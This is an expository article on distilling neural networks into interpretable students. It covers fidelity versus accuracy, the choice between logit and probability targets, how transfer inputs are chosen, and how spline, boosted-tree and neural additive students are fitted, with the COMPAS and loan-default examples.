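# Distilling neural networks into additive and sparse linear models

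## What it means to copy a network with a simpler model

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which training tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Given a loan applicant's income, debts and work history, a trained network might return the probability that the applicant will default. Almost nobody can tell from the parameters how that probability would change if the applicant earned a little more. One solution is to collect the network's outputs on many inputs and fit a second model to them that is simple enough to read. Researchers call this distillation. The network is the teacher, the simpler model is the student, and the inputs used to fit the student to the teacher's outputs are the transfer data.

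What the student learns from matters more than anything else about it. An ordinary model of loan default learns from loans that did or did not default. A student needs no such outcomes: its target for each applicant is whatever number the teacher gave, and training minimises the average squared gap between the two,

(1/T) Σₜ [F(xₜ) − S(xₜ)]²

where F is the teacher, S is the student, and x₁ to x_T are the transfer data. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, used this loss to copy networks that work on tabular data, meaning data with one row per case and one column per feature. Since the student's weights or curves fit the network's outputs, people read them as a description of the network. A student that serves this purpose is a surrogate.

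The technique began as a way to save computing power. In 2006 Cristian Bucila, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil compressed large ensembles (collections of models that pool their predictions) into single small networks, some with a thousandth of the parameters. In 2014 Jimmy Ba and Caruana trained shallow networks to mimic deep ones. The shallow networks became as accurate as some deep networks, which they could not do when trained on the original labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). In their test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when it was also trained to match the outputs of a larger network, which made 67. The small networks in all this work were no easier to interpret than the models they copied. Copying networks into readable models has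 a separate, older history, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) traces back to TREPAN, a 1995 method by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik for extracting a decision tree from a network. From 2017 on, Tan, Caruana and their co-authors used distillation to produce models whose curves a person can plot and inspect.

### Weights, curves and the logit

The plainest student is a linear model, which gives each feature x one weight w and adds a constant b:

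S(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

A sparse linear model has the same formula, with most of the weights exactly zero. Sparsity makes the model easier to understand, since people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. For example, Sharad Goel and colleagues proposed a score for predicting whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in the clothing. The stop records contain about forty features, and the rest get zero points.

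With one weight per feature, the tenth year in a job has to count exactly as much as the first. An additive model (usually GAM, for generalized additive model) drops this restriction and replaces each product with a function:

S(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each f is a shape function, a curve that gives one feature's contribution at every value of that feature. For example, the curve for years employed might fall steeply over the first three years and then stay flat. Each shape function can be a spline (a smooth curve built from joined polynomial pieces), a group of small decision trees, or a small neural network. If they are all small neural networks, the model is called a neural additive model, or NAM. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues proposed NAMs in *Neural Additive Models* for settings such as healthcare.

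A sum can take any value, but a probability must stay between 0 and 1. When the teacher is a classifier, the simpler model's terms therefore usually add up to a logit instead of a probability. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, log(p/(1−p)). A probability of one half has a logit of 0, and smaller probabilities have negative logits. The formula p = 1/(1+e^(−z)) converts a logit z back into a probability.

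Suppose an additive student of a loan-default network has a constant of −2.0. For one applicant, the curve for debt ratio contributes +1.1 and the curve for years employed contributes −0.4. The total is −2.0 + 1.1 − 0.4 = −1.3, or a probability of about 0.21. This is an estimate of the network's output for this applicant, which is itself a predicted probability of default. The contributions add up only on the logit scale. A contribution of +1.1 always triples the odds, but it raises a probability of 0.12 to 0.29 and one of 0.95 only to 0.98. Because the two scales differ in this way, a student that copies the network's logits can learn different curves from one that copies its probabilities.

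Additive models also have a blind spot. Opening a window cools a room in January and warms it during a heatwave in July, so there is no such thing as the effect of the window, only its effect at a given outdoor temperature. This is an interaction: the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. An additive model of room temperature has to give "window open" a single contribution for all seasons, which will be some average and may come out near zero. A pairwise additive model, or GA2M, repairs this by adding functions of selected pairs:

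S(x) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The second sum runs over the chosen pairs, and a reader can inspect each pair function as a heat map. The terms iGAM and explainable boosting machine, both common in this literature, refer to versions that build their functions from trees. Tan and colleagues point out that adding pair terms can make the copy match the network more closely but also make it harder to interpret, because there is no longer one curve per feature.

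### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely a student reproduces its teacher's outputs on inputs held back from training, while accuracy is how well a model predicts the real outcome. People easily confuse the two, and all four combinations of high and low fidelity and accuracy occur in practice.

Ideally, the teacher is accurate and the student copies it closely. On records of pneumonia patients, one of the networks that Tan and colleagues trained had an AUC of 82.2%, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Its additive student reproduced the network's logits with a root-mean-square error of 0.35 and had the same AUC.

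A close copy of a bad teacher is more misleading, because fidelity alone doesn't show how accurate the teacher is. The same researchers predicted loan scores with two networks, a tiny one with eight hidden units and a much larger one. The tiny network's student had an error of 1.15 against its teacher and 2.82 against the real scores. The large network's student had errors of 1.74 and 2.35, so it copied its teacher less closely but predicted the real scores more accurately. This problem is fairly general, because a crude teacher is often easier to imitate.

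A student with low fidelity is usually less accurate too. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, a short single-author preprint, trained a network on the function x·sin(x). The network explained 98% of the variance in the data, while a straight line explained none of it and was equally useless as a copy of the network. But a loose copy can also be more accurate than its teacher. In another test, a network was trained on Californian house prices from the middle 80% of the income range and tested on homes in the top tenth. There, a linear student captured only about 65% of the variance in the network's outputs, but its errors on real prices were smaller than the network's (roughly 0.84 against 0.93). Plausibly, the network extrapolated badly and the student was too simple to reproduce its errors.

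In the preprint's test on medical insurance costs, a linear student matched the network with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.92 but scored only 0.67 on the real costs. The network scored 0.87, and a linear model fitted directly to the costs scored 0.78. It is believable that the student did worse than the direct fit, but the size of the gap is odd. If both linear models were least-squares fits scored on their own training data, the gap of 0.11 between them would be the part of the network's error that a linear correction could remove. The network's whole error is only 0.13, so almost all of it would be linear, which would be strange for a network that beats linear regression. Some of the gap probably comes from details of the fitting or the data split. Even so, Eshbaugh is right that high fidelity to the network doesn't justify reading a student's weights as facts about insurance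 costs.

### What the copy leaves out

Hinton and colleagues proposed thinking of a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a model of a different form can preserve. They suggested that researchers had been slow to explore distillation because of a tendency to equate this knowledge with the network's parameter values. The student model copies the mapping, and a reader can learn from a good copy which features move the output, in which direction and over what range. Tan and colleagues count it as an advantage that their method needs only the network's outputs on a training set, not access to its internal structure.

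The copy contains no information about the steps the network takes between input and output. Two people can both answer 42 when asked for six times seven, one from memory and the other by adding up sevens, and their answers alone don't show which method each used. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation also matches the model's internal mechanism step by step. An additive or linear student is meant to achieve only behavioural faithfulness. *Latent Debate* (2025) makes the same distinction, calling such a student a conventional surrogate and one that also approximates the model's internal organisation a structured surrogate.

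Perfect agreement would not change this. For tree ensembles it is actually attainable: *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a 2020 method by Thibaut Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer that turns an entire ensemble into one decision tree with identical predictions everywhere. The single tree is the same function as the ensemble, but the ensemble still arrives at each answer by combining many trees. (Whether anyone can read the single tree depends on how large it turns out to be.)

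Some researchers use the word surrogate more broadly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also applies it to explanations of a network's internals, such as circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a task. The paper judges every explanation by how well it answers a stated set of causal questions about the network. By that standard, an additive student is a legitimate but limited explanation, because it can predict the effect of changing an input but not the effect of disabling one of the network's components.

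A student can match nearly every output it was trained on and still be wrong about which inputs the original model depends on. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a copy can reproduce the scores fairly well by using race even if COMPAS never does. This is a stronger objection than the one about hidden mechanisms, because which inputs a function depends on is a property of the mapping itself. Rudin prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

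### Training a readable model directly

Every form described above can also learn directly from real outcomes. An additive model fitted to actual defaults is readable in the same way, but it doesn't explain a network, because it wasn't trained to copy one. Rudin argues that people should build such models for high-stakes decisions and stop explaining black boxes altogether.

Rudin argues that a copy with perfect fidelity would make the original redundant, so any copy worth having alongside the original must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person relying on it does not know which. There are also two models to debug instead of one. On structured data with meaningful features, she says, complicated models often have no significant advantage in accuracy. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules using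 only age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. In her own work on electrical grid failures in New York, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger gains came from being able to read the results and correct the data.

More recent evidence is less one-sided. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for the black box and 0.900 for a spline-based additive model fitted directly to the outcomes, a small but real loss. The paper also turned explanations of the black box into predictors and found that these came close to the black box on its datasets, so keeping the complicated model and explaining it lost little. These results are compatible with Rudin's claim, because she denies only that a trade-off is *necessary*. She also objects to comparisons on a fixed dataset because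 they leave out the rounds of reading and repair that a readable model makes possible. Still, it is too optimistic to predict that a readable model will lose no accuracy on the next dataset.

Rudin's advice is for whoever chooses the model, but an auditor usually arrives after that choice, and a better model of re-arrest doesn't explain the score already in a defendant's case file. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) addresses this situation. The company behind a score often won't release the model or let outsiders run new cases through it, so the auditor has only a table of past cases with their scores, their real outcomes and some of the features. ProPublica obtained its COMPAS data in this form through a public records request to Broward County. The auditor trains the student, here called a mimic model, on the scores and an outcome model of the same class on the real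 outcomes, then compares the two curve by curve. Rudin's warning about race applies even more strongly here. If the score relied on a feature missing from the auditor's table, that feature's influence can appear in the mimic model as the influence of a correlated feature.

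## Choosing the inputs to query and the outputs to copy

Before fitting begins, someone has to choose which inputs to use and which form of the teacher's output the student should copy. Both choices can change the student's curves.

### Labels, probabilities and logits

A network that classifies loan applicants computes a logit F for each applicant and converts it into a probability p. A cut-off, usually one half, then turns the probability into a predicted class, or hard label. The student can copy any of these. It can also copy a softened probability, which comes from dividing the logit by a number T, the temperature, before converting it:

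p_T = 1/(1 + e^(−F/T))

The table gives all four targets for two applicants, with the usual loss for each target. The student's logit, probability and softened probability are S, s and s_T.

| Target | Applicant A | Applicant B | Usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | default | default | −log s (or −log(1−s) if the label is "no default") |
| Probability | 0.990 | 0.999 | (p − s)², or cross-entropy: −p log s − (1−p) log(1−s) |
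| Softened probability, T = 5 | 0.715 | 0.799 | T² times the cross-entropy between p_T and s_T |
| Logit | 4.60 | 6.91 | (F − S)² |

Hard labels discard the most information about the network's predictions. If a network puts nearly every applicant's risk of default below one half, then predictions of 0.02 and 0.30 both become "no default", and a student trained on the labels has almost nothing to learn from.

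Probabilities keep the difference but compress it near 0 and 1. Applicants A and B differ by only 0.009 in probability, as do two applicants at 0.500 and 0.509. In logits, A and B are 2.3 apart and the other two only 0.04. A student that confuses A with B therefore incurs a large squared error on logits but very little on probabilities. That makes logits the better target for rare events, where the interesting differences lie between, say, 0.001 and 0.01. But a student trained on logits may also use up its flexibility fitting the difference between −9 and −11, even though both mean that the event practically never happens.

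The choice of outputs to copy varies with the purpose. Tan and colleagues wanted explanations and copied logits. Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues wanted fast predictors and, for two-class problems, used squared error on probabilities (*Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation*, 2020).

Raising the temperature T from 1 to a high value takes the student from copying probabilities to very nearly copying logits. When T is large, p_T is close to 1/2 + F/(4T), which is linear in the teacher's logit F. The factor T² offsets the shrinking differences between the teacher's and student's probabilities, and the loss approaches (F − S)²/8, apart from a constant that doesn't depend on the student. With many classes, a higher temperature also makes the runner-up classes count for more. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate temperature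 between 1 and 5 for each row, depending on how widely the teacher's probabilities spread.

One result in that paper seems to favour hard labels. On five small datasets, a student network reached an average AUC of 0.863 with hard labels and 0.829 with the full softened loss. But these hard labels were the real outcomes, and the teacher affected only the weight of each row, so the better-scoring model was barely a student. The reported p-value of 0.004 is also impossible for the test the paper names, a Wilcoxon test on one difference per dataset, because its p-value cannot go below 0.03 with five datasets. And the comparison measured accuracy, not fidelity to the teacher, so it gives no reason to discard the teacher's probabilities when the student is meant as a surrogate.

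### How the scale creates interactions

An additive student can sum its terms on one scale while the loss compares its output with the teacher's on another. For example, the student can sum its terms to get a logit and convert it to a probability, which the loss compares with the teacher's probability. The scale used for the sum usually matters more, because it determines which teachers the student can copy.

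Suppose a network gives a baseline logit of −4, and each of two features adds 2 when present. The network is additive on the logit scale. In probabilities, an applicant with neither feature has a risk of 0.018, one feature raises it to 0.119, and both raise it to 0.5. The features therefore interact on the probability scale, since each adds 0.101 to the risk on its own and 0.381 when the other is present.

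A student whose terms add up to a probability can't reproduce this. If all four combinations are equally common, the best such student in squared error gives each feature a contribution of 0.241, and it assigns an applicant with neither feature a probability of −0.052. With a pair term it would fit perfectly, and a reader might conclude that the network had learned something special about the combination. The reverse also happens: a teacher that is additive in probability generally has interactions in logits. A statement that a network contains an interaction is therefore incomplete until it names the scale. (A proprietary score may come on neither scale, in which case an auditor has to calibrate it first.)

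### Where the inputs come from

The easiest inputs to get are the teacher's own training rows, without their labels. New rows from the same population are better, and they don't need known outcomes. For example, a lender may have thousands of recent applications from borrowers who haven't had time to default. Fakoor and colleagues point out that reusing the training rows introduces the same sampling error twice, once when the teacher learns from them and again when the student copies the teacher on them.

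Tables rarely come with many spare rows, so people also make synthetic ones. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) traces the idea to 1996, when Leo Breiman and Nong Shang "smeared" training rows into similar ones to build a single tree from an ensemble. The best-known procedure is MUNGE, from the 2006 compression work of Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil. The blog post *Model Compression and MUNGE* implements it in code for continuous features, in these steps:

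1. Rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1, and make a copy of the table.
2. Take a row in the copy and find its nearest neighbour.
3. For each feature, with a chosen probability, swap the two rows' values and add noise. The row gets a random draw from a normal distribution centred on the neighbour's old value, and the neighbour gets a draw centred on the row's old value. The standard deviation is the gap between the old values divided by a chosen constant.
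4. Do the same for every other row, and save the altered copy.
5. Start again from the original table until there are enough synthetic rows, then run the teacher on them.

If two similar applicants have rescaled incomes of 0.40 and 0.46 and the constant is 2, the standard deviation is 0.03. The applicant at 0.40 gets a new income near 0.46, and the other gets one near 0.40. Because the applicants were already similar, the new values usually fit the rest of each row. The post's author warns that the output is very sensitive to the swap probability and the constant.

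Fakoor and colleagues also start from real rows, but use Gibbs sampling to redraw one feature at a time from an estimate of its distribution given all the other features in the row. After one pass, the rows are still close to the real data. Further passes add variety, but if the estimate is poor, the rows drift towards combinations of values that don't occur in reality.

A cruder method shuffles each column of the table independently, which preserves each feature's distribution but removes any dependence between features. Because the features are then independent, the additive student with the lowest squared error has a simple form. Each feature's contribution at a given value is the network's average output when every row is given that value, minus the overall average output. But the shuffled table will contain 22-year-olds with thirty years in the same job. No training data constrained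 the network's outputs for such applicants, yet those outputs count as much in the student's loss as any others. They may therefore distort the student's curve for years employed, even though no such applicant can exist.

### Another population, another student

More generally, a student that minimises squared error is the best fit under the distribution of the queried inputs, which I'll write as Q:

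S_Q = the student S that minimises E_Q[(F(x) − S(x))²]

If the network is exactly additive on the chosen scale, an additive student can match it everywhere, and any Q that covers the same inputs gives the same student. Otherwise the student can't match the network everywhere, and Q determines where its errors fall. Suppose a network adds 1 to the logit only when an applicant is self-employed and has a mortgage, and the two features are independent among the queried applicants. The additive student's logit rises by 0.9 for self-employment if 90% of those applicants have a mortgage, but by only 0.1 if 10% do. Both students correctly describe the network's average behaviour in the population queried, so a curve means little without a description of that population.

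Fakoor and colleagues put a limit on the cost of querying the wrong distribution. Let P be the real distribution, m the number of queried rows and V a measure of the student's flexibility. If the discrepancy between teacher and student is at most 1 on any row, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

average discrepancy under P ≤ average discrepancy on the queried rows + √((V − log δ)/m) + ‖P − Q‖₁

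More queries shrink the square root but don't change the last term, the distance between the two distributions. The formula is only an upper bound, so the mismatch may do less harm than the bound implies.

*GEAR* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) queried the teacher on synthetic rows and discarded any labels that came with them. With its main generator, going from one synthetic row per real row to ten raised the students' average AUC on two-class problems by 0.98 points. Going from ten to forty added only 0.29. Students that used rows from a simple generator often did worse than students that used real rows alone, even with many more queries. These students were neural networks built for fast prediction. An additive student is less flexible and needs fewer rows to fit, so it probably gains less from extra synthetic data, while the mismatch between synthetic and real data can distort it just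 as much.

All of this assumes that the analyst can run the teacher on any input. An analyst with the network on their own computer can do so, and for text can query it with copies of a document that have some words masked. An auditor who has only a fixed file of scored cases can still train a student on the file, but can't add synthetic rows, change one feature of a case to see whether the score moves, or fill in regions where the file has no cases. At most, the auditor can give some rows more weight than others.

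### Teachers that already have the answers

Training rows are a particularly bad choice when the teacher is a tabular foundation model, a recent kind of network pretrained on many tables. To make predictions on a new table, the model takes the labelled rows as part of its input, along with the rows to predict, and its parameters stay fixed. If a row to predict is also among the labelled rows, the input already contains its label. Tanna and colleagues describe the effect on a dataset with five classes. The teacher typically spreads its probability over two or three classes for rows outside the labelled table, but it gives more than 99.9% to the true class for rows inside it, so a student trained on those outputs is copying the labels.

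*Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) calls this teacher identity leakage and borrows the remedy from stacking, a method of combining models. The analyst splits the rows into, say, five folds, gives the teacher four of them with their labels, and collects its predictions for the fifth. The analyst repeats this for each fold, so that every row gets an out-of-fold prediction, made without that row's label. The number of folds doesn't seem to matter much. Tanna and colleagues got indistinguishable results with three, five and ten folds in a trial on 20 datasets.

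Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, use out-of-fold predictions whenever the teacher was fitted to the training data or received it as input. A teacher that has done neither can predict the training rows directly. Synthetic rows don't need folds either. When Qin and colleagues query the teacher on synthetic rows, they give it the whole labelled table.

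For an ordinary network the leak is usually milder, though an overfitted network's predictions on its training rows are also pulled towards the recorded labels. Out-of-fold predictions have a drawback for explanation here, because they come from five networks, each trained on four-fifths of the data, and none of these is the network in use. A student trained on their outputs describes what the training procedure tends to produce. To describe one particular network, including whatever it has memorised, the analyst should copy that network's own outputs, preferably on fresh rows.

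### Copying the teacher's mistakes

Out-of-fold predictions prevent label leakage, but they don't correct the teacher's systematic errors. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) studies how such errors pass to the student. In its setting, the teacher learns from labelled data, and the student must predict well on unlabelled inputs that may come from a different distribution. The standard approach fits the student to the teacher's predictions. The paper's alternative trains the teacher to predict the student's errors on the labelled data, uses those predictions to correct the student, and repeats until the student stops changing.

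A simplified case shows why this helps. Suppose a teacher always recovers 80% of the signal it learns from, and the true value is 100. A student that copies the teacher's prediction ends up at 80, however much data there is. If the teacher instead estimates the student's error, a student that starts at 0 has an error of 100, which the teacher estimates as 80, so the student moves to 80. The remaining error is 20, which the teacher estimates as 16, so the student moves to 96. The next step takes it to 99.2.

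Yamamoto and Wainwright prove a version of this for kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth functions and shrinks them. They fix the teacher's amount of shrinkage and construct a class of problems on which direct copying does badly. Its worst-case error stays above a constant at every sample size beyond a minimum, even with the best tuning of the student. On the same problems, the worst-case error of their method falls towards zero at the fastest rate any method can achieve. The theorem shows only that such problems exist, and other biased teachers may cause less error. In their simulations with small neural networks, direct copying also levelled off at a higher error than their method.

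A student meant to explain the teacher should inherit these errors, though they are a fault in a student meant to predict. Suppose a loan network underestimates the risk of people who have just changed jobs. An auditor needs a student that underestimates it too, because a corrected student would hide the error the audit is meant to find. The corrective method also has to retrain the teacher repeatedly on new targets, so it cannot describe a network whose parameters are already fixed.

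The same reasoning applies to the more common practice of mixing real outcomes into the student's loss. In the final stage of their method, Qin and colleagues weight the teacher's probabilities at 0.7 and the real labels at 0.3, which makes sense for prediction. But if the network puts a group's default risk at 0.10 and the group's real default rate is 0.20, a flexible student trained with those weights will predict 0.13, which matches neither the network's estimate nor the real rate.

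## Training additive students from splines, boosted trees and small networks

Training chooses an additive student's constant and curves together, to minimise the average squared distance from the teacher's outputs:

(1/T) Σₜ [F(xₜ) − b − f₁(xₜ₁) − … − fₚ(xₜₚ)]²

How training does this depends on whether the curves are splines, sums of decision trees or small neural networks.

The objective leaves the constant undetermined. Adding 1 to the curve for debt and subtracting 1 from the curve for years employed changes no prediction. The usual remedy is to subtract from each curve its average over the training rows and add these averages to the constant. The constant then equals the teacher's average output, and a curve's height shows how far a given value moves the output above or below that average. Agarwal and colleagues point out that centring also keeps the model's average output the same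 when a curve is deleted.

The best curves also satisfy a simple condition. Take the teacher's output and subtract the constant and every curve except one. At each value z, the remaining curve should equal the average of what is left:

fⱼ(z) = average of F(x) − b − Σₖ≠ⱼ fₖ(xₖ) over the rows with xⱼ = z

The traditional fitting method, backfitting, applies this formula to one feature after another until the curves stop changing. Suppose 40% of loan applicants have both high debt and a short job history, 40% have neither, 10% have only high debt, and 10% have only a short job history. The teacher's logit is −3 with neither, −2 with one and −1 with both. The average logit is −2, so each feature should contribute +0.5 when present and −0.5 when absent.

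Backfitting reaches these numbers gradually. Applicants with high debt average 0.8 above the mean, so the debt curve starts at ±0.8, although part of that comes from their short job histories. The job curve is then fitted to what remains and gets ±0.32. The second round gives ±0.61 and ±0.44, and further rounds bring both towards ±0.5. An analyst who used marginal plots, which average the teacher's output at each value of a feature without subtracting the other curves, would assign ±0.8 to both features and predict −0.4 instead of −1 for applicants with high debt and a short job history. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, a revised version of the distillation study, note that marginal plots recover the parts of an additive function only if the features are independent.

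### Splines

A spline student builds each curve from a fixed set of simple functions, the basis, and training finds only their weights:

fⱼ(x) = Σₖ βⱼₖ Bₖ(x)

For a cubic regression spline, the analyst places several points, called knots, along the feature's range. The curve is a cubic polynomial between knots, and neighbouring pieces agree in value, slope and curvature at the knots. With ten basis functions for each of 22 features, the student has about 200 weights.

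Many knots allow a curve to wiggle, so the fit adds a penalty for bending to the squared error:

Σₜ [F(xₜ) − S(xₜ)]² + Σⱼ λⱼ ∫ fⱼ″(x)² dx

The second derivative f″ is zero for a straight line and large where a curve bends sharply. If λⱼ is zero, the curve can bend as much as its knots allow. If λⱼ is very large, the curve becomes a straight line, and if all the curves are straight, the student is an ordinary linear model. Both terms are quadratic in the weights, so once the analyst has fixed the λs, solving a system of linear equations gives the best weights for all the features together, without cycling through them.

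The λs usually come from cross-validation, which fits the student on part of the data, measures its error on the rest and keeps the values with the smallest error. Tan and colleagues fitted cubic regression splines with mgcv, a package for the statistical language R, and used cross-validation to set the smoothing.

A student usually needs less smoothing than a model trained on real outcomes. Of a hundred applicants with a default risk of 0.1, about ten default and ninety don't, and a flexible curve can easily fit this randomness. A teacher that predicts a risk of 0.1 gives the student that same target for all hundred. The teacher's predictions still scatter around the student's curves because the teacher includes interactions that an additive student can't reproduce.

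For the same reason, the validation error should measure the distance to the teacher's outputs; otherwise the smoothing will be chosen to fit the outcomes instead of the network. It isn't clear that the published experiments did this. In the revised paper, Tan and colleagues say they tuned the explanations for accuracy on validation data, and define accuracy as agreement with the original labels. A surrogate tuned that way is partly a model of the outcomes, though the effect on their curves is probably small.

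### Boosted trees

Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, ran the first large-scale comparison of methods for fitting additive models, with both splines and trees as shape functions. The explainable boosting machine grew out of this line of work. It uses cyclic gradient boosting, which resembles backfitting but takes much smaller steps. For a student, the procedure is as follows:

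1. Set the constant to the teacher's average output and every curve to zero.
2. Take the first feature and compute each row's residual, which is the teacher's output minus the student's current output.
3. Fit a small decision tree to the residuals, allowing it to split on this feature only. A tree with two splits divides the feature's range into three intervals and predicts the average residual in each.
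4. Multiply the tree's predictions by a small learning rate, such as 0.01, and add them to the feature's curve.
5. Recompute the residuals and move to the next feature. After the last feature, return to the first. Stop when the error on held-out rows no longer falls.

The trees that make up a feature's curve split only on that feature, so their sum is a step function of it. A student made of thousands of trees therefore reduces to one lookup table per feature, and making a prediction requires only looking up one value in each table and adding them.

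The small learning rate keeps the order of the features from mattering much. In the example with debt and job history, the two features matter equally to the teacher, but full steps gave them 0.8 and 0.32 after one round, with the larger share going to whichever was fitted first. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first round gives 0.080 and 0.075. Boosting usually stops before the curves fully converge, so an uneven start could otherwise remain in the finished student.

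Single trees are also sensitive to the sample. A tree trained on one random sample of applicants might split at 2.9 years of employment, and a tree trained on another might split at 3.3. The usual precaution is bagging, or running the whole procedure on several random samples of the rows and averaging the curves. Tan and colleagues bagged their tree students for this reason.

Trees can reproduce a sudden jump, which a spline tends to turn into a slope. This seems to matter when the target is a real outcome. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work by Caruana and others in which additive models made of splines smoothed away real details and were less accurate than tree-based ones. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on small regression datasets, ranking them by mean absolute error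 on each. The explainable boosting machine had an average rank of 2.26 and the spline package pyGAM one of 4.65, slightly worse than linear regression, even though both additive models received the same interaction terms. One possible cause of pyGAM's surprisingly poor result is that it applies a default amount of smoothing unless the user searches for a better one.

These comparisons don't show whether splines or trees make better students, because a network's output may be smoother than the outcomes it was trained on. The direct evidence comes from five teacher networks with two hidden layers, which splines copied as closely as trees did or very slightly more closely.

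### Neural additive models

In a neural additive model, each curve is a small network that takes one feature and returns one number. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute how a network's error depends on each parameter, is used to train all the subnetworks at once. Agarwal and colleagues tried two subnetwork designs. One has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, or about 6,400 parameters per feature. The other has a single layer of 1,024 units of a new type they call exp-centred (ExU).

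They introduced ExU units because ordinary networks had trouble with jagged curves. In their test, the input took 100 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, and each value had its own randomly chosen probability of a positive label, between 0.1 and 0.9. They drew 100 labels per value and trained a network for 10,000 passes through the data. The network had 1,024 ordinary rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It was large enough to fit every jump but learned a fairly smooth curve. A network with three hidden layers did the same.

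An ExU unit computes

h(x) = g(eʷ (x − b))

where w and b are the parameters and g is usually a ReLU with its output capped at 1. A sharp jump requires a steep slope. An ordinary unit's weight would have to grow to about 150 to produce a slope of 150, while an ExU unit needs only w = 5. The cap confines the slope to a short interval. With w = 4, the output rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.018 and is flat everywhere else, so a change to this unit alters the shape of the curve in one place only. Training starts with w around 3 to 4, which makes the initial curve jagged, and Agarwal and colleagues found this necessary. With ordinary initial weights, ExU units struggled too.

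ExU units don't let a network represent anything new. Agarwal and colleagues mention in a footnote that the ordinary network's difficulty disappears when each training step uses the whole dataset instead of a small batch, so the difficulty comes from the training, not the network's capacity.

As originally defined, an ExU unit with a ReLU can learn from negative inputs, because the ReLU is active wherever x exceeds b, and b can be negative. *Higher-order Neural Additive Models* (2022) argues that it can't, because eʷx is negative for negative x and the ReLU then returns zero, but this proof leaves out b. The unit does have a milder restriction, which is that its output can never fall as x increases, since eʷ is always positive. A falling curve therefore needs negative weights on the units' outputs.

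Units that fit jumps so easily also fit noise. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training. Two further measures apply to whole features. An output penalty adds the squared height of the curves to the loss, and feature dropout leaves out entire subnetworks at random. For a student with squared error, the full loss is

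(1/T) Σₜ { [F(xₜ) − S(xₜ)]² + (λ₁/p) Σⱼ fⱼ(xₜⱼ)² } + λ₂ × (weight penalty)

The output penalty keeps a curve near zero unless the data support a contribution. In a surrogate, it also shrinks the estimates of the teacher's real effects, though usually not by much. If the features are independent, it divides each curve by 1 + λ₁/p, where p is the number of features. With λ₁ = 0.3 and 17 features, the curves shrink by less than 2%.

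Feature dropout is meant to help with correlated features. If income and credit limit carry nearly the same information, a model can assign the whole effect to either one. Randomly leaving one out during training makes the model assign some of the effect to the other. However, Agarwal and colleagues' tuning set the dropout rate to zero on four of their five datasets and to 0.05 on the fifth, COMPAS, so most of their published curves were made without feature dropout.

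Finally, they average an ensemble of networks trained on different random splits of the data, 20 for each test fold in their main comparison. They also shade their plots to show where the data are dense and draw each network's curve as a thin line. Where these lines spread apart, the data don't determine the curve.

Neural additive models are about as accurate as tree-based additive models. On Californian house prices, their root-mean-square error was 0.562, against 0.557 for explainable boosting machines and 0.492 for an unrestricted network. On credit scores, the corresponding errors were 3.490, 3.512 and 3.324. The choice of unit often made little difference to accuracy. On intensive-care records, models with ExU units and models with ordinary units both had an AUC of about 0.829, although the ExU curves were much jumpier, so comparing accuracy doesn't show whether the extra jumps are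 real.

### A neural additive model as a student

All these models learned from real outcomes. To train one as a student instead, the analyst replaces each outcome with the teacher's logit, removes the final step that converts the output to a probability, and uses squared error as the loss. The architecture stays the same, but some of the precautions become less important.

The 2020 paper *Interpretable Machine Learning with an Ensemble of Gradient Boosting Machines* warns that large subnetworks may overfit a small dataset, while very small ones may miss the shape of the curve. An analyst who can query the teacher can avoid much of this problem by using it to label more rows. An auditor with a fixed file of scores can't, but the scores at least contain none of the randomness of individual outcomes.

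ExU units are also less useful if the teacher is an ordinary ReLU network. The network's output is continuous, and if it is also fairly smooth after training, a student with ExU units may add jumps that the teacher doesn't have. ExU units make more sense for copying an ensemble of trees, whose output changes in steps.

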